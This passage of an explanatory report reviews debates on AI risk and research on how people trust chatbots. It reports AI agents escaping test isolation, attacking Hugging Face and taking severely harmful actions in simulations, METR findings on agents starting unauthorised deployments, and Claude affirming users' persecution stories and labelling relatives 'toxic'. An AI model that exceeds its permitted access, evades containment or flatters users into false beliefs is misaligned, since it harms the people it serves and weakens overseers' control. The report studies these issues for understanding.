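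Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A very capable system can still have little power if people limit what it can reach, audit what it does and keep ways to stop it. Engineers already use such methods for other unreliable or hostile systems, and the methods don't require the system to have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would hand important decisions to a system that had not already proved reliable in less important ones.

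The incidents support much of this view. Anthropic believes that its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, and that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three it studied closely. Preventing these failures did not require a theory of machine minds.

But the incidents also weaken the assumption that systems gain access only after they have been shown to be reliable. Mistakes at two of the most safety-conscious and best-funded AI companies gave Claude free access to the internet and let OpenAI's agents work together, without anyone deciding to allow it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Slow adoption also offers little protection, because AI companies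 use their newest models on their own research long before a hospital or bank would. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for the companies that build the models.

### The people behind the agents

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise salvation from AI and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the technology is. In their view, both groups distract from current harms such as surveillance, bad automated decisions and poorly paid work, and talk of rogue machines hides the role of the companies that build and deploy them.

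The incidents partly support this charge. A headline such as "AI agents hacked Hugging Face" leaves out the people who launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards that protect its products, in tests that an outside partner had set up wrongly. Describing what an agent "wanted" can make such decisions sound like events that nobody controlled. The companies are responsible for what they ran, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

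Still, knowing who is responsible for a system does not tell us how it will behave, which is also useful to know. The charge also fits some people who worry about extinction better than others. A company that describes its product as almost too powerful to control may benefit from that description. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which places the responsibility on people.

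Bender and Hanna's point about distraction concerns priorities rather than facts. Money and attention are limited, so a regulator that spends its time on imagined futures may neglect people whom a faulty benefits system is harming today. Some measures would help with both kinds of harm, including outside audits, records of what agents did and legal liability.

### Which claims the evidence supports

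The claim about superior ability has strong support in mathematics and growing support in hacking. Epoch AI's and Kirgis's studies of AI research gave weaker results, and the incidents provide no evidence about political judgment or large-scale persuasion. Being better than people at some consequential tasks may be enough to cause a disaster, but keeping power against human opposition would probably take a wider range of abilities.

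The evidence best supports the claim that training does not reliably produce the intended aims. Two leading developers got behaviour they did not want, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed problems this severe. But the behaviour Anthropic found stayed within the assigned exercises, and it saw no sign of goals beyond them. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, though 30% is still far too high.

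The agents could sometimes do real damage, but they could not survive a determined effort to stop them. METR studied this question at four large developers in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report*, agents could plausibly have started small deployments without permission but could not have made them robust against active attempts to shut them down. This assessment predates the Hugging Face attack and the models behind it.

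People corrected the systems in every known case, though not always quickly. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they gained a foothold. By then many had already stopped running, for reasons investigators could not establish. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents in August, about seven months after it happened. Slow detection is worrying, but it does not show that correction will fail, since none of these agents was trying to stay in control permanently.

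None of this evidence yields a probability of extinction, and the measured rates depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found serious break-ins in seven runs, but most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, which gave it that opportunity, the rate was 80%. Neither figure is the chance that a model will cause serious harm in a given year of use, or that its successors will end human control.

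Aviation engineers can learn about crashes from near misses because they have also studied crashes and know how small failures combine into large ones. Nobody has seen an AI system take lasting control, so nobody knows how many incidents like these would come before it, or whether any would. Developers could respond to the incidents by fixing the problem while it is still small, but they could also learn to prevent only the failures that are easy to see.

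## How people read, trust and rely on model output

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. ELIZA looked for a keyword in each sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "you" and "me", and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the reply could be a question about what made the user think so. If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later wrote that people quickly became emotionally involved with the program. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

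*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes the "ELIZA effect", a term Douglas Hofstadter discussed, as people's habit of crediting a machine's words with more insight than they contain. ELIZA is a clear case because anyone can read its rules and see that nothing in them represents the user's troubles, so the users must have supplied the understanding themselves. Bender and her co-authors made a similar point in 2021 about readers of LLM text, but nobody can check whether an LLM understands by reading a short list of rules.

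### How many people think a chatbot is conscious

In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences. About two-thirds thought there was some chance that it could. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reported the result under a headline that most people say yes. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further by extending the claim to AI models in general.

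The headlines overstate the finding, because the two-thirds includes everyone who chose 2 or more on a 100-point scale, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly lacks conscious experience and 100 that it clearly has it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale with 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. They found that 57% chose a number above 1, but the median was 6 and the mean 21.5. Most of these people were reluctant to rule out consciousness, which is a much weaker position than believing in it.

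On average, the 2024 respondents gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for abilities such as reasoning, memory and planning, but 12 for experiences such as happiness, fear and guilt. Someone who says that a chatbot "thinks" may therefore not believe that it feels anything.

Such answers are hard to interpret. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, and that nobody has systematically studied which states of mind people express when they say one is. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs and goals to systems while accepting that the systems have none.

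### Whether use increases it

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it conscious. In the 2024 study, Colombatto and colleagues asked about several kinds of AI and found no detectable link between consciousness ratings and how often people used general chatbots. They did find a link for companion apps such as Replika. Each step up an eight-point frequency scale went with a consciousness rating 4.5 points higher, which gives a predicted difference of about 31 points between people who never used such apps and those who used them several times a day. Some of the heavy ChatGPT users in the earlier survey may also have used companion apps.

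*Digital Companionship* (2025) found a similar divide between users of different products. Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience at 5.43 on average and ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.14, a gap of more than one standard deviation. But people who already find machines companionable are more likely to download Replika, so the products may not account for the whole gap.

Random assignment removes this problem. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among those who chatted, people who had wanted company or support at the start saw the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect). Loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing it as humanlike (0.03). The study detected no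 effect on people's social health, but only 155 people completed it, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial that varied the chatbot itself. The researchers made five versions of one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations or subtracting it. Adding the pattern made the model "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

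| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot was more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Whether AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Whether AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relying on the chatbot between conversations | +2.7 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |

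This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people believe about AI in general. The change in belief about whether AI really is conscious took repeated contact. In a parallel study with a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which could be chance. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it does not show that using a chatbot, whatever its manner, makes people more inclined to see a mind in it.

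The result matters commercially because developers choose how warm their products are. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. On the trial's scale, where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.3. In the trial, attachment peaked at 0.5, and the warmest version put people off.

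### Taking a chatbot's advice

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see a mind in a chatbot follow its advice more readily. Participants answered quiz questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. When the two answers disagreed, participants switched 58% of the time.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent were more likely to switch, while people who thought it more conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to (a correlation of −0.10). Yet the people who thought it more conscious also said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (0.25), so a questionnaire about trust would have misrepresented their behaviour. A quiz on populations is a narrow test, though, and someone asking for advice about a divorce may care much more about whether the adviser can feel.

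The advice was no better than the participants' own knowledge. They changed their answers on about 22% of all questions, but their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%.

### What these beliefs reveal about the model

The researchers took the advice in that quiz from people who had answered the same questions earlier, not from ChatGPT, so that they could control how accurate it was. The experiment is evidence about how people treat advice with ChatGPT's name on it, and its results don't depend on how ChatGPT works internally.

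In other studies, people perceived a mind or a memory where there was none. Guingrich and Graziano's control group attributed some mental states to the word games they played. In the British trial, some participants talked to versions that had no access to earlier conversations. They still rated the warm versions as more personalised than the cold ones, by 13 points out of 100.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether people say it is. It cites a survey in which passages of self-reflection and emotion did more than displays of knowledge to make LLM dialogue seem conscious, though for some respondents the same passages made it seem less conscious. A developer can train a model to produce or avoid such passages, so their presence is weak evidence of conscious experience.

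These findings support the stochastic-parrot account's claim that readers supply meaning of their own, but not its claim that the model works without reference to meaning. People would probably also read too much into the words of a system that did understand, as they do with horoscopes, which are written by humans. Sceptics are no better informed, since the 43% of respondents who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness had not examined its activations either. User surveys don't show what a network contains, which researchers can investigate by editing its representations.

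### Disempowerment in real conversations

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what people ask chatbots about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, without reading them individually. Two of the four lead researchers worked at Anthropic.

One group of researchers calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In the researchers' example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It could press her to put economic growth above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position,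 and she might submit it because she is short of time.

Losing a skill does not count in itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where he wants. Deferring to someone else counts only if it leads a person to false beliefs or to choices that go against their own values.

The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 conversations a day on a service that handled 100 million a day.

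In some of the worst conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers could see only single transcripts and usually did not know what a user valued or did next. The classifier may flag a conversation in which someone asks for a script and gets what she would have said anyway, although she is only delegating and has lost nothing. Sharma and colleagues did find some actual harm. A few users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't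 me".

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This trend comes only from conversations on which users chose to give feedback. It may have appeared because different kinds of people began giving feedback, or because users came to trust the assistant with more personal matters. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

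Users rated the troubling conversations more highly than average. This is a problem for developers who train models on human ratings, because people will probably give a good rating to a model that has just told them they were right. In the British trial, the warm versions began 11 points ahead on how engaging people found them, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4, and sadness at the end of conversations had grown. After a month, the warm versions had brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

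Some people who worry about existential risk see a larger danger here. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could lose its influence without any hostile takeover, as AI gradually replaced people in the economy, culture and government. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI assistants might emerge before this replacement, and might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected their human members' values. Their data cover individual chats, so they provide no evidence about whether this is happening to institutions.

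### Invented citations in court

Court records are a different kind of evidence, because a judge has usually established what happened. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, with a few exceptions that he describes as judgment calls. He does not try to count every fake citation.

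| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives the earliest of these counts, and the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the next. Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor, reported the October figure, including 1,492 cases in the United States. Between June and October the database grew by about five cases a day.

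More lawyers now use chatbots, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases. Charlotin may also add older decisions as he finds them. The growth therefore does not necessarily mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many filings involved AI. The count does show that warnings have not been enough. Charlotin has recorded over two thousand more cases since *Mata v. Avianca* made the danger famous in 2023.

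Specialised products have reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though the tools retrieve real documents. A lawyer who pays for such a tool may well check its answers less carefully than a free chatbot's, which could cancel some of the benefit.

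Judges still hold the person who files a document responsible for its errors. In one case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who submit invented citations sometimes win because they were right on the merits. Judge Linda Kevins of New York said that such citations waste the time of courts and opponents, and can damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

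### Explaining the work or doing it

Relying on AI can hinder students' learning even when its answers are right. If students learn through the effort of working things out, they should learn more from a chatbot that explains a problem or sets practice than from one that does the work for them. A researcher could test this by later giving students an exam without the chatbot.

This possible loss complicates the example of the sailor with GPS. Ray and Guest argue that people who hand over mental work give up the repeated, grounded activity that thinking consists of, which no finished essay can replace. That may not matter to a professional who needs a routine letter, but a student loses the thinking that the assignment was for, even if the essay says exactly what the student believes.

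### Accounts that place agency in use

If a model's effects depend this much on its design and the task, asking only what the model is may be a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, partly by simplifying it. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text into something a person can question. On this view, researchers should spend less time asking whether models are intelligent agents and more time asking who gains from them, who loses, and which institutions could keep them in check.

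The comparison fits a chatbot that summarises what people have written better than it fits the systems of 2026, which have done things no library catalogue has, such as proving a famous conjecture and breaking into a company's database. Farrell and his colleagues could reply that markets also produce results nobody planned, and that societies control markets with laws and institutions, without treating them as minds.

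Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a related conclusion by defining an autonomous agent by three conditions. It must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms that arise from this self-maintenance, so that some things are good or bad for it. And it must be the source of its own actions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, since it builds its own membrane, needs the sugar to survive and steers itself. An LLM meets none of them fully, because engineers maintain it, its training goals come from outside, and it mostly waits for a prompt.

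This is a far stricter standard than software companies apply when they call a model with tools an "agent". It also comes from the study of living things, so it is unsurprising that software fails it. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that LLMs could easily count as agents on an older view, in which thinking is processing representations of the world. Their argument is also little reassurance about safety, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage without having a membrane to maintain.

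Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", but they focus more on how it changes its users' agency. Unlike a notebook, which only stores a writer's thoughts, a model that completes sentences as someone types can supply the next thought before the writer has formed it, and she may accept it as her own. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention takes shape between the person and the machine. This plausibly describes what went wrong for the Claude users who sent messages they later felt they had not written.

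They also worry about unequal power. For decades, a teenager and a large company could run much the same software on a personal computer. But only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and they decide what it learns from and how it answers everyone else.

Razeghi argues that people should treat a model's reading of a statute or a poem as one candidate interpretation, which they have to compare with others and take responsibility for. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, which holds that readers always approach a text from a particular history and set of assumptions. The typical mistake is to treat the model's reading as settled, without asking what sources and values it depends on or what a dissenting judge would say. He calls one form of this mistake "overreliance drift", in which people check fluent answers less and less until their oversight is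 only nominal.

As a remedy, he proposes a written procedure for important decisions. The people and the system list several interpretations, record the assumptions and values behind each, and compare the interpretations with the evidence. They choose one and note what remains in dispute, and then a named person authorises the decision. Scientists check a model's ideas in a similar way before accepting them, but no program can certify that a reading of a constitution is correct.

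Razeghi presents a conceptual argument and no experiment, so it is unclear whether the procedure would work. It would take much more effort than looking up a case name, which hundreds of lawyers failed to do. It seems most useful where an institution such as a court or hospital can require it. The procedure doesn't depend on his view that models lack real understanding, because a judge would want alternatives and sources from a brilliant human clerk too.

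### Whether the metaphor matters

People who argue over whether to call a language model a parrot, a library, a colleague or a market usually assume that the choice of metaphor affects how the public behaves. To study this, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for a metaphor for AI, collecting more than 12,000 responses over a year for *From Tools to Thieves* (2025). The metaphors became noticeably warmer and more humanlike over that period. The metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human-likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI.

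That link is substantial, but a person who calls AI a thief may distrust it because of the metaphor or may have chosen the metaphor because she already distrusted it. The British trial comes closer to showing cause, since the warm versions of the chatbot led people to see it less as a tool and more as a friend. However, the researchers changed how the chatbot behaved, not how it was described.

Emily Bender is mainly concerned with responsibility. In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she discusses how careless metaphors and humanlike descriptions can hide harms and let people avoid answering for them. Barandiaran and Almendros think the parrot metaphor now has a similar fault. They argue that people who see a model as only a dumb statistical machine may conclude that its dangers would disappear if everyone stopped taking it seriously.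 They add that the comparison is unfair to parrots, which are living agents with needs and feelings.

Researchers could test both predictions on users. They could describe the same chatbot differently to different groups, include some wrong answers in its output, and count how many each group catches.
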